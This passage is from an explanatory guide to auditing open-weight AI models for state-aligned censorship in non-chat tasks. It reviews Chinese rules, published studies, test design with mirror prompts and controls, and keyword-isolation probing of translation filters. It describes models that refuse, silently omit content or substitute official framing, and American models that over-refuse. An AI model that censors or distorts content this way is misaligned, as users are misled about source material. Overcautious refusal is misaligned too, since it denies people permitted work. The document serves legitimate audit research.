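# Auditing open-weight AI models for state-aligned censorship in translation, summarization, coding and other non-chat tasks

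## Why a downloaded model may carry a state's political restrictions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People use these models to answer questions, and also to translate documents, condense reports, write software and sort records. Some developers give away their models' files, so a translation agency or a hospital can run a model on its own machines. Many of the best of these free models are Chinese. Developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the Chinese developers that publish their models.

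The companies behind these models work under Chinese rules that restrict what generative AI may produce about politics. Researchers have repeatedly asked Chinese models about Tiananmen Square, Tibet or Taiwan, and the models have often refused to answer. Far fewer researchers have checked whether the same restrictions alter tasks where politics is incidental, such as translating a news story that happens to mention a dissident. An audit for state-aligned censorship in non-chat tasks checks for such changes. Here, "state-aligned" means that a change moves the output towards a government's political restrictions, whether or not anyone intended that change in that particular task.

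### Weights, training and hosting

A model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program that runs the model converts the user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Any political tendencies are encoded in the same numbers as the model's grammar and arithmetic, not in a readable list of forbidden subjects, so an auditor has to infer them from the model's behaviour.

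Developers set a model's weights in two stages. They first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts the next word better. If that text rarely mentions an event, the model will have little to reproduce about it, and a large share of state media in the text can bias how the model describes events. Developers then tune the model by training it on examples of good answers or by rewarding answers that human or automated raters prefer. If the examples include refusals to discuss certain subjects, the model becomes likely to refuse when similar words appear again, possibly in a very different kind of request.

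An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. A hosted model is one that users reach through a company's app or its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The company may filter what goes into a hosted model or what comes out. A user who runs the model privately avoids those filters, but everything that training put into the weights is still there.

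### What Chinese law asks for, and of whom

The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits it from producing material that incites subversion of state power or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

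Article 17 also requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to the regulator's November 2026 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 1,245 services had completed this filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which call on a model that someone else has already filed, had completed a lighter registration.

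Enforcement affects how models are developed. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 PNAS Nexus article by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, quotes the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign during which the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote stricter rules for collecting text from the web. Article 2 of the Measures covers services to the mainland public, and a set of files on a download site is not obviously such a service. Pan and Xu describe the Measures more broadly, as requiring government approval of all Chinese models before release.

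The legal text leaves open how a company proves that it complies. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, fills that gap: the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted it. The letter T marks a recommended standard, and the American researchers who published a translation in 2026 find it unclear how enforceable its stricter parts are. Still, it supports the filing process, and its requirements are concrete:

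- **Training text.** Providers must filter all of it, and must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy". That category includes the political risks, which closely follow Article 4.
- **Output.** At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 listed risks. The sample comes from a bank of at least 2,000 test questions in every language the service supports, with Chinese and English as the examples.
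- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list and at most 5 percent of those on another. The second list has to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs".

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. As written, then, a company cannot meet the 90 percent requirement just by filtering the output of an unchanged model. It has to change the model itself, and the standard offers "safety fine-tuning" as one way to do so. Anyone who downloads the weights gets those changes too. The standard also limits refusals, so a model would fail if it refused to answer whenever China's history came up, or if it often answered in forbidden terms. The safest course for a developer is a model that answers fluently and acceptably, and censorship in such a model is harder to detect in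 an audit than in one that refuses.

No rule obliges a company to ship these changes to users in other countries. The most likely reason it does so is that it has trained one model, which it offers as a service at home and publishes for everyone else, and a second version without the political tuning would mean extra work and some political risk. This is an inference about motives, but Webster also writes that Chinese models carry some political discipline in the weights at release. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that restrictions in the weights go along with every copy of a model and every product built on one, while restrictions in a company's servers affect only that company's service.

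Beijing may eventually regulate the publication of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which basic models circulate freely, the strongest undergo a security review and the most sensitive stay in the country.

### Hard and soft censorship

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides censorship by language models into two kinds. Hard censorship is an open refusal, an error message or an irrelevant stock reply in place of the requested work. Soft censorship is a response that looks complete but omits or plays down important elements. Neither definition requires intent, since an outsider usually cannot establish it.

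They split hard censorship further by its probable origin. An error message, or identical text returned for many different prompts, suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in varied, natural wording suggests tuning, and is the form to expect when someone runs the weights privately. Soft censorship is more troublesome for the user because a missing summary is obvious, but a reader must know the original to notice that a summary omits a paragraph's worth of content.

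### What direct questions have shown

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They wrote 145 questions of the form "Please tell me about ...", drawing on events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

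In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model exceeded 2.8 percent. The supporting information from Pan and Xu shows that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements such as the 1989 protests, followed by ethnic issues, and seldom refused on leaders and policies.

Besides refusals, Pan and Xu counted answers that missed the key facts entirely, and found three forms. Some disputed the question. One Chinese model, for example, answered that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, such as one that described internet regulation without mentioning the Great Firewall. Still others were made up, including the claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear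 weapons.

DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. This second measure is weaker evidence than the first because BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at a little over 8 percent, fall within the American range. A model may also invent a biography because it lacks information, either for reasons unrelated to censorship or because censorship reduced the available training text long before anyone built a model.

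All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but for each model that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. This suggests that gaps in Chinese-language text are not the whole cause, since asking in English should then have removed most of the problem. The gap between the two groups shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, so a general lack of ability in the Chinese models cannot explain it. Pan and Xu note that they observed a difference but did not prove that regulation causes it. Their sample is also old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and all four came out before the national standard took effect.

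In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. The four hosted Chinese models, Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86.1 percent of the requests when they were set in China, 24.0 percent when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent when they were set in an invented place. General caution about political requests would have produced similar refusal rates in all three settings.

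American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 22.9 percent against zero, so some of the effect may reflect caution about activism in a country where it is dangerous. The Chinese models also gave more evasive answers, which neither helped nor openly refused, in Chinese (23 percent) than in English (2 percent). Some steered the user towards official channels, for instance. An auditor who counts only refusals would miss these evasive answers.

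Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' platforms as refusals, so the 86.1 percent figure reflects more than the model weights. Two small open-weight models, one Llama and one Qwen, had combined refusal rates of 36.8 percent for China and 22.2 percent for the foreign setting. This gap is far smaller, and it is based on only two models.

### States other than China

The broadest study, by Noels and colleagues, analysed 156,486 replies to the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The replies came from 14 models or model settings from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Only 3.3 percent were refusals, a much lower rate than Pan and Xu found, as one would expect because the names were not chosen for their sensitivity in China. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more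 often about people born in China than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, so not every refusal is evidence of state influence.

The researchers counted a model as softly censoring if it left out a point that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned, such as a crime a politician was accused of. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such points. These results are weak evidence, because only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures in the English comparison had any accusation on which enough models agreed, most of the models compared were Western, and models that write shorter answers will omit more whatever their politics.

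The evidence on Russia comes almost entirely from this study. Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and refused most often about people born in Russia. But both were hosted services that returned stock texts, which suggests filters on the companies' servers. The study includes no Russian model run from published weights, and such tests are hard to find anywhere. There is even less evidence on other states that restrict political speech. What follows is therefore mostly about China, and a method validated on Qwen may not work unchanged on a Russian model.

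### When the content is already there

All these results concern requests that require the model to supply political content or help with a political act. A model that translates or classifies text is given the content, and tests by Liu and colleagues show how much that can matter. Kimi gave a user a practical plan for organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city but declined for Chinese cities. The researchers then asked the four Chinese models, in Chinese, to label requests of this kind by how much each request would help people act together. Each model received 432 labelling prompts. Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen refused none, while Doubao refused 62, all about organised political action in China.

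So a high refusal rate in conversation predicts little about labelling, at least for three of these models, but other tasks may still be censored. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A word or an association can evidently trigger a refusal even when the user has no political purpose. Labelling also requires very little output, whereas a model translating a dissident's speech has to write out every sensitive sentence, which is much closer to what the tuning discourages.

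## Deciding what counts as censorship and building the test material

Before running any model, an auditor needs to define censorship precisely enough that two people scoring the same output would usually agree, and to assemble test items with suitable controls. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later. For example, if the prompts would make any cautious model refuse, statistical analysis can't show that the refusals reflect Chinese state censorship.

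### Five outcomes

Dividing censorship into hard and soft is too coarse for scoring because "soft" covers several different failures. In non-chat work, it helps to look for five outcomes: refusal, omission, replacement with official wording, lower quality, and a changed label or decision.

Refusal is the easiest form of censorship to recognise. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which regularly sends models the words "repeat after me" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page. Although the task requires no opinion or knowledge, DeepSeek's API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for some pages.

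Omission means that the output leaves out something in the source text. Some models in the same test agreed to repeat a page but stopped partway through. But models often leave things out for reasons unrelated to censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, mostly by asking them to describe politically sensitive pictures. In 84.7 percent of the responses, the model missed an expected fact or got one wrong, and most of these failures were omissions with no official slant. An omission is therefore weak evidence of censorship until the auditor knows how often the model drops comparable details from harmless material.

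Replacing content with official wording is more distinctive. When asked in April 2025 to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan, DeepSeek gave a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Models in the image study described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade" and a detention facility as a "vocational skills education and training center".

Scorers need a rule for such phrases because official wording is sometimes correct, as in a faithful translation of a government press release. Yang and colleagues listed the expected facts for each picture in advance, and counted a response only if its framing favoured the official account relative to that list. Auditing translation or summarization is easier because the source text determines what the output should contain.

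Lower quality covers output that is complete and on topic but worse than the model's usual work, such as a program without a basic security check or a noticeably thin draft of a letter. Pan and Xu's chat results include a crude example. Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average than the other models. On the 30 less sensitive questions, the lengths were very similar, except that GPT-4o wrote far more than any other model. Length is a poor measure of quality, but comparing sensitive items with the rest is the right way to find work that is worse only on the sensitive ones.

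A changed label or decision can occur in any task where the model outputs a category, a score or a choice. A model that screens grant applications might mark one from a Tibetan cultural society as "high risk" and an otherwise identical one from a Breton society as "routine". Errors are evidence of censorship only if they lean one way. In the labelling test by Liu and colleagues, the four Chinese models agreed with the researchers' own labels between 86.9 and 100 percent of the time, but these figures don't show which way the disagreements went.

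A single output can show several of these outcomes, so the auditor should record each separately. In the image study, an auditor counting only refusals would have reported that Alibaba's Qwen image models were becoming more open. Across four successive generations, refusals went from 9.0 to 5.4, 2.0 and 4.6 percent of responses, while official framing rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 percent.

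### Global and local censorship

Even a clear refusal may have nothing to do with a state. In *R1dacted*, a study of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of restriction. They call it global censorship when R1 and a set of reference models from other developers all refuse, for example when someone asks how to build a bomb. They call it local censorship when R1 withholds an answer that the reference models give.

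They had a practical reason for the distinction. The only relevant test set they found was a collection of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive in China, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. R1 censored a substantial portion of the prompts, but so did OpenAI's o3-mini-high, an American model, which censored around 83 percent. That leaves roughly 200 prompts on which R1 could have censored an answer that o3-mini-high gave. Many of the prompts were harmful requests that involved China, so a test of R1 alone would have counted much ordinary safety training as Chinese censorship.

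A later test set, PSP ("politically sensitive prompts"), appears to reuse the same collection. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) describe its 3,600 items in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* Half are rewritten to fit six countries from a Hugging Face collection that matches that description and contains, by their count, about 1,330 prompts. The other half derive from tweets that X had removed or withheld. A DeepSeek model did the rewriting, instructed to make the contentious issue explicit so that the prompt would reliably trigger a model's safeguards.

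Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the prompts, Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39 percent, and a Llama model retrained by DeepSeek refused 26 percent. These results suggest that the prompt set measures general caution at least as much as political censorship.

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking each model a milder question, whether it could answer questions about the topics in the prompt, and counting any refusal as censorship. Refusal rates fell for all seven models. Llama 3.1 8B still had a rate of 27 percent, but that figure excludes the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant, nonsensical or mere repetition. GPT-4o's rate was 7 percent. The study had no equally mild questions on harmless topics for comparison, so it cannot show how many of the remaining refusals are political. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure soft censorship.

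The distinction between global and local restrictions is useful, but it depends entirely on which models are compared. In AI Watchman, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat pages about American political figures more than any other category, while the other models' refusals followed different patterns. That restriction is local to GPT-4.1, yet there is no evidence that a state required it. If the reference set includes a second Chinese model, a restriction that both Chinese models share will look global. To call a result state-aligned, an auditor needs to find that the reference models do not share it and that it is consistent with the state's known restrictions. The choice of reference models is disputed.

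### Where sensitive items come from

For non-chat tasks, an auditor needs names and topics to use as triggers, and whole documents to translate, summarize or label.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has compiled lists of names and keywords that Chinese chat apps and other services block. These lists are direct evidence of what companies suppress, and they suit tasks where a single name can appear in otherwise ordinary material, such as a customer spreadsheet. But they give the blocked words without context, so someone still has to write a plausible document around each one. The lists also differ from company to company and go out of date.

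Human rights reports give fuller accounts, with dates and details that a scorer can check an output against. The Human Rights Watch reports that Pan and Xu used cover 2015 to 2022. But such reports record abuses, some of which people in China may be free to discuss. To choose their 30 less sensitive questions, Pan and Xu used their own judgement and then searched for each subject on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine, to see how much information was available. The same check would improve any list. Pan and Xu drew up theirs in June 2023, with social-media events mostly from 2011 and 2013, and they advise others to update it.

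AI Watchman has the widest range of subjects. Of its 421 topics, 401 come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and earlier research had found the other 20 to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. Dai and colleagues matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, so the set contains real documents, including plenty of harmless ones for comparison. DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the pages on the 20 Chinese topics, compared with 2.5 percent of all pages in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese. GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of the pages on the Chinese topics.

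Twenty topics don't cover much about China, though, and an encyclopedia article doesn't read much like a contract, a police complaint or an angry post. The researchers also used DeepSeek through its API, so a filter on the company's servers may have caused some of the refusals.

The best source of realistic documents is probably China Digital Times, a bilingual media organisation founded in 2003. It archives articles that censors or websites have deleted from the Chinese internet, with dates and topic labels assigned by people. A translator for a newspaper or a human rights group might handle texts like these. However, the archive includes only what someone managed to save, and it excludes what writers never dared to publish. A deleted article may contain just one offending sentence, so the auditor has to read each article and mark the sensitive passages.

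Most of this material concerns China, but the tweets in PSP come from Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The tweets need sorting before use, because X removed some under its own rules and others at a government's request.

Any fixed list misses events that happen after it is compiled. AI Watchman, for instance, uses versions of Wikipedia pages from the summer of 2025. A growing archive such as that of China Digital Times is more useful for covering new events. Recent items are especially valuable because a developer cannot have trained a model on an event that happened after the model's release. If the model softens a news report about such an event, it must be reacting to something general in the text, such as a mention of police and protesters, rather than to a memorised topic.

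Language coverage is a worse gap. The questions by Pan and Xu and the pages in AI Watchman exist only in English and Chinese, and the R1dacted prompts only in English, Chinese, Korean and Farsi. Many of the items are about Tibetans and Uyghurs, but none is in Tibetan or Uyghur. Dai and colleagues used machine translation for Chinese, and an author fluent in Chinese looked over some of the results. Filling the gap this way is risky in languages that translation software handles badly, because errors in the test item could easily be mistaken for omissions by the audited model. The auditor would need native speakers to write or check the items.

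### How R1dacted turned 1,965 articles into 10,030 prompts

Naseh and colleagues collected the title, date, topic labels and web address of 1,965 articles from the China Digital Times archive. They compiled a long list of sensitive keywords from these and other material on the site, then used ChatGPT to reduce it to 96 categories and subcategories, including named people, historical events and broader subjects.

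GPT-4o then wrote 1,164 questions, with 10 for each person, 14 for each event and 20 for each of the remaining categories. The researchers also collected questions by real people from two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million posts. They kept posts of moderate length that contained a sensitive keyword, and had GPT-4o select those that were about China, were in English, contained a question and made sense. They also removed duplicates and links.

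To exclude global censorship, they discarded every prompt that at least one of three models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe or harmful. This rule is strict, since a single overcautious American model can exclude a prompt that the other two would answer. Finally, they sent the remaining prompts to R1 and kept only the approximately 10,030 that it censored, roughly 90 percent of which came from social media. R1 had responded to 97.3 percent of these prompts with a formulaic statement favourable to China and openly refused the other 2.7 percent.

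The last step makes the set useless for estimating how often R1 censors. The researchers discarded every prompt that R1 answered properly, so its censorship rate on the English prompts is 100 percent. A model that censored one question in a thousand would also score 100 percent if its prompts were filtered the same way from a large enough pool.

The generated questions make up 10.3 percent of the final set, or about 1,030 prompts, so nearly nine in ten of the original 1,164 passed every filter. The final set alone isn't enough to calculate the same share for the social media posts.

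To compare categories, Naseh and colleagues later generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and counted all the answers. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, but only about two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward. These are real rates, but they apply to direct questions on subjects chosen for their sensitivity. They do not carry over to other tasks, since R1 showed no censorship when the same researchers had it translate and summarize sensitive articles.

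Selection also distorts comparisons between models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but the set could not include any question that QwQ refuses and R1 answers. The American models used as filters have an even bigger advantage, because the researchers had already removed every prompt those models flagged.

The prompts are still useful for writing triggers for other tasks, because their wording has triggered censorship in R1 at least once. But to estimate how common censorship is, the auditor should choose items by a rule that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, such as taking every tenth article in an archive, and keep them all however the model responds.

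### Writing matched controls and mirror prompts

A matched control resembles the sensitive item in length, difficulty and genre but lacks the sensitive content. A mirror prompt is a matched control that changes only the country. Both are worth writing because they rule out different explanations.

Suppose a model must translate short news items from Chinese into English, and one invented item reads, "Police in Chengdu detained a labour lawyer on Tuesday after she handed the city government a petition with 3,000 signatures." The mirror prompt sets the same events in Toulouse. Another control keeps Chengdu but removes the politics, so the item reads, "A library in Chengdu thanked a retired lawyer on Tuesday after she handed the city government a collection of 3,000 books."

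If the model leaves out the number of signatures when translating both the Chengdu and Toulouse petitions, it may be avoiding details about detentions in general. If it also leaves out the number of books, it probably just omits details when it translates. Chinese politics is a likely explanation only if the model omits the number from the Chengdu petition alone.

Liu and colleagues used mirror prompts of this kind, setting requests in China, abroad and in invented places. The requests covered 18 policy topics, and all versions were about 55 words long. The researchers included invented towns, such as Kingsport and Fairhaven, in case the models were reacting to the place names themselves. They also wrote 12 apolitical requests, some of which asked for help organising a community activity. Among the Chinese models, asking for help with organising raised refusals by 8 percentage points in the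 apolitical requests and by 27 points in the political ones. The apolitical requests made it possible to tell that part of the effect was a general reluctance to help people organise.

Test material has to account for page length. In AI Watchman, 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals included length as a reason. One of the pages it refused to repeat for this reason was "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", which is longer than about 97 percent of the pages in the set. Yet GPT-4.1 repeated longer pages in more than 380 instances. An auditor whose controls were all short pages could not tell whether the length or the subject caused the refusal.

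Mirror prompts work best for incidents that could happen anywhere, such as a petition, an eviction or a strike. Changing the country of a famous event produces a falsehood. A model asked to summarize an article about tanks clearing protesters from central Paris in June 1989 might object simply because the event never happened.

The alternative is to pair sensitive subjects with real parallels. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with Western counterparts, matching Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, for example, and Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese Americans. Such pairs use real events but match only loosely, because the events differ in scale, in how much people have written about them and in how far the government concerned admits what happened. Any of these differences could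 affect a model's answer.

Frank also excluded three prompts from the comparison as "confounded", two about COVID and one about censorship. In each of the other 29 pairs, at least one Chinese model had censored the Chinese version but not its parallel. The three excluded pairs therefore seem to be the only ones without this difference, and leaving them out widens the measured gap. This is a mild case of the selection problem in R1dacted. An auditor should drop a faulty pair before seeing results, or report the figures with and without it.

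The number of pairs matters too. When Frank screened 46 models with 8 prompts per condition, differences seemed widespread. With 32, most of the differences disappeared, and the rest were concentrated in a few Chinese models.

### The four-cell comparison

Controls show how the audited model handles harmless material, but not whether the sensitive items are harder, for instance because they contain more legal terms or unusual names. Checking this requires a reference model to process the same sensitive and control items, which gives four cells, one for each combination of model and item type.

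In this example with invented numbers, an auditor has both models translate 200 sensitive news items and 200 controls, then counts the translations that omit or soften at least one fact marked in advance.

| Invented figures | Sensitive items | Control items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Reference model | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

The quantity of interest is called the difference-in-differences. If A stands for the audited model's rate, R for the reference model's rate, and the small letters s and c for sensitive and control items, the formula is:

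D = (A_s − A_c) − (R_s − R_c)

Here D = (18 − 6) − (7 − 5) = 10 percentage points. The raw figure of 18 percent would have exaggerated the problem, because the audited model also damages 6 percent of harmless items. Subtracting those leaves 12 points. The reference model does 2 points worse on sensitive items than on harmless ones, which suggests that the sensitive items are a little harder for any model. Subtracting those 2 points leaves 10 that neither the audited model's general error rate nor the difficulty of the items explains. The auditor should repeat the calculation for each of the five outcomes, since a model could score zero on refusals and 10 points on omissions.

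The same formula applies to the refusal rates that Liu and colleagues reported. The gap between requests set in China and those set in a foreign democracy was 62.1 percentage points for the Chinese models and 22.9 for the American ones, so the difference-in-differences is 39.2 points.

The subtraction assumes that, without any political tuning, the sensitive items would have caused both models the same extra trouble. That assumption becomes doubtful when one of the rates is close to zero. Yang and colleagues compared 155 sensitive images with 45 milder ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao. The Chinese models used official framing in 18.38 percent of responses to the sensitive images and 3.54 percent of responses to the milder ones. For the non-Chinese models, the rates were 5.92 and 0.37 percent. The researchers report a difference-in-differences of 9.28 percentage points.

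The comparison reverses when the same data are expressed as ratios. The rate on sensitive images was about 5 times the control rate for the Chinese models and 16 times for the others. The second ratio is almost meaningless because it depends on just two control responses, which is why the researchers used differences. Still, an auditor who chooses between differences and ratios after seeing the results can pick the more striking one, so it is better to choose beforehand.

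The choice of reference model can matter even more. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 equally harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models' extra refusal of political requests was 18.4 points with four American models as the reference, but −0.9 when GPT-4o and Gemini were left out. An auditor using only one American model could have reported either a large effect or none, depending on the model. Publishing the result for each of several reference models at least makes that dependence visible.

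## Testing translation

*Lost in Translation* (Ruo, Knockel and Reichert, 2024) presents the best-developed test for censorship in translation. It covers online translation services, which can filter text on the company's own servers, rather than open-weight models. Its findings are therefore not evidence about what a downloaded model does, but much of its method can be used to test one.

### What five online translators removed

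Between September and November 2023, the researchers tested the translation websites of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Youdao, plus Microsoft's Bing Translate. Bing behaves differently for users in China, so the researchers made their requests appear to come from a Chinese internet address. All the translations were into English.

They used two lists from earlier Citizen Lab research. One contained the names of 18,863 people who had widely read Wikipedia articles and whom many users searched for on Bing, according to *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023), a study of search engines in China. The other contained 505,904 censorship rules, mostly words and phrases, that researchers had found in other Chinese products. Testing with the second list is bound to find more censorship, but it favours content that other companies already block, whereas the names can reveal censorship that researchers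 did not expect.

Across the five services, Ruo and colleagues found 11,634 different rules.

| Service | Rules found with the names | Rules found with the known rules | What happens to the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 344 | Test not completed | Error message, no translation |
| Baidu | 3 | 131 | The sentence or line disappears |
| Bing | 3 | 31 | Everything disappears |
| Tencent | 4 | 2,452 | Usually the sentence or line disappears |
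| Youdao | 45 | 9,414 | The sentence or line disappears |

Only Alibaba displayed a message, "Query csi check not pass", which would not have meant much to most users. The other four removed text without notice. On Tencent, 15 rules blanked the whole translation, and all of them matched references to Xi Jinping.

The number of rules found is a poor measure of how much a service censors. Alibaba limited how fast the researchers could send requests, so they never finished the longer list there, yet Alibaba seemed to censor the most. Youdao's total may be inflated. One of its "rules" is the character for "screw" repeated six times, followed by characters that suggest a nickname for Xi. Nobody would write such a rule by hand, and the researchers suspect that Youdao was partly using a machine-learning classifier. Their method could only record the classifier's behaviour as a list of keywords.

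The researchers sorted 286 of the rules by subject. Most of the censorship was political or religious, covering dissidents, Party leaders, Falun Gong, criticism of the government and the Tiananmen crackdown. All five services blocked Xi Jinping's name. Some rules blocked coded references such as "May 35th", meaning 4 June. Only one of the 286 concerned erotic material, which other Chinese platforms censor heavily. Nearly all the rules were in Chinese or English, though Tencent also blocked a few Uyghur terms, mostly related to Islamist extremism, and the name of one Tibetan politician.

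Apart from Bing, the services censored users outside China in the same way. Ruo and colleagues cite traffic estimates that Baidu Translate had nearly five million users outside mainland China in April 2024.

### Telling censorship from a failed connection

An empty output box may mean that the service censored the text or that the connection timed out. The researchers needed a detection test, a rule for deciding from the output alone whether the service had suppressed something. Papers on internet censorship call this an oracle. The researchers' test relied on the fact that no service changed a long string of digits.

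To test Xi Jinping's name, for example, a tester could enter 18724467 on the first line, the name on the second and 87425473 on the third. If the service deletes only censored lines, the test program waits for the last number to appear, which shows that the translation has arrived. If the middle line is then missing, the service has censored the name.

This fails when a service deletes everything, including the digits. In some cases the researchers could count lines instead. Three lines of input produced three lines of output, even if all three were blank, so three blank lines meant the service had processed the text and deleted it.

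Where counting lines was impossible, the program first entered only the opening number and waited for it to appear in the output. It then added the test phrase and the closing number. If the closing number appeared, the program could check the translation as usual. If the opening number disappeared, the service had received the new text and deleted everything, because a broken connection would have left the opening number on the screen. This method was slower because each test needed two exchanges with the server, so the researchers used it only as a last resort.

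### Finding the words responsible

A blocked text may contain hundreds of harmless words. Baidu, for instance, blocked 曹政奭, the Chinese name of the South Korean actor Jo Jung-suk. When the researchers removed the first two characters, Baidu still blocked the third, 奭. It looks like a person with a load on each shoulder, and each load contains the character for 100. People use it to mock Xi's claim that he used to carry 200 jin (100 kilograms) of grain. An auditor who tested only the full name might have wrongly concluded that Baidu was censoring the actor.

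To automate this search, Ruo and colleagues assumed that each rule is an ordered combination of keywords. The rule "chairman + June 4 + incident" blocks any text that contains those three terms in that order, whatever comes between them. An algorithm called component-aware binary splitting (CABS) finds the keywords by cutting the text and checking whether the service still blocks what remains.

Suppose a service has the rule "chairman + incident", which the tester doesn't know, and blocks the sentence "The chairman never spoke about that incident again". The real algorithm works with characters, but the idea is easier to follow with whole words:

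1. Remove the second half. The service translates "The chairman never spoke", so the cut removed something that the rule needs.
2. Remove only the last quarter. The service also translates "The chairman never spoke about that".
3. Remove only the last word. The service blocks "The chairman never spoke about that incident", so the last keyword ends with "incident".
4. Test "incident" alone. The service translates it, so the rule must have another part.
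5. Repeat the search on the earlier words, keeping "incident" at the end. The service blocks "The chairman never … incident", translates "The … incident" and blocks "The chairman … incident". The other keyword therefore ends with "chairman".
6. Test "chairman … incident". The service blocks it, so these two words are enough.

That makes eight tests, whereas trying every pair of words in an eight-word sentence would take 28. In place of the dots, the program inserts a rare character, usually ‰, so that two fragments don't accidentally form a new keyword. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) introduced the algorithm for the chat app WeChat, where it needed on average 10.3 percent as many messages as the previous method.

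The algorithm relies on the service giving the same answer each time, which it doesn't always do. When Ruo and colleagues retested Tencent's rules to see how much text each one removed, 4 to 5 percent no longer had any effect. Tencent may have changed its list, or different servers may have had different lists. Knockel and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in search engines, and accepted a rule only after isolating it twice more over about three hours.

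### Filtering the input or the output

A translation service can check the text a user enters, the translation, or both. If it checks only the text entered, it may miss an English phrase that matches a rule once translated into Chinese.

To find out which text each service checked, Ruo and colleagues first used Google Translate to put the service's own rules into English. They then had the service translate each English phrase twice, once into Chinese and once "into English", which leaves it in the same language. Since the input is identical both times, a service that checks only the input will block both versions or neither. They counted two things:

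- x is the number of phrases for which the service blocked one version but not the other.
- r is the number of phrases that came out in Chinese even though the service would have blocked that Chinese text as input.

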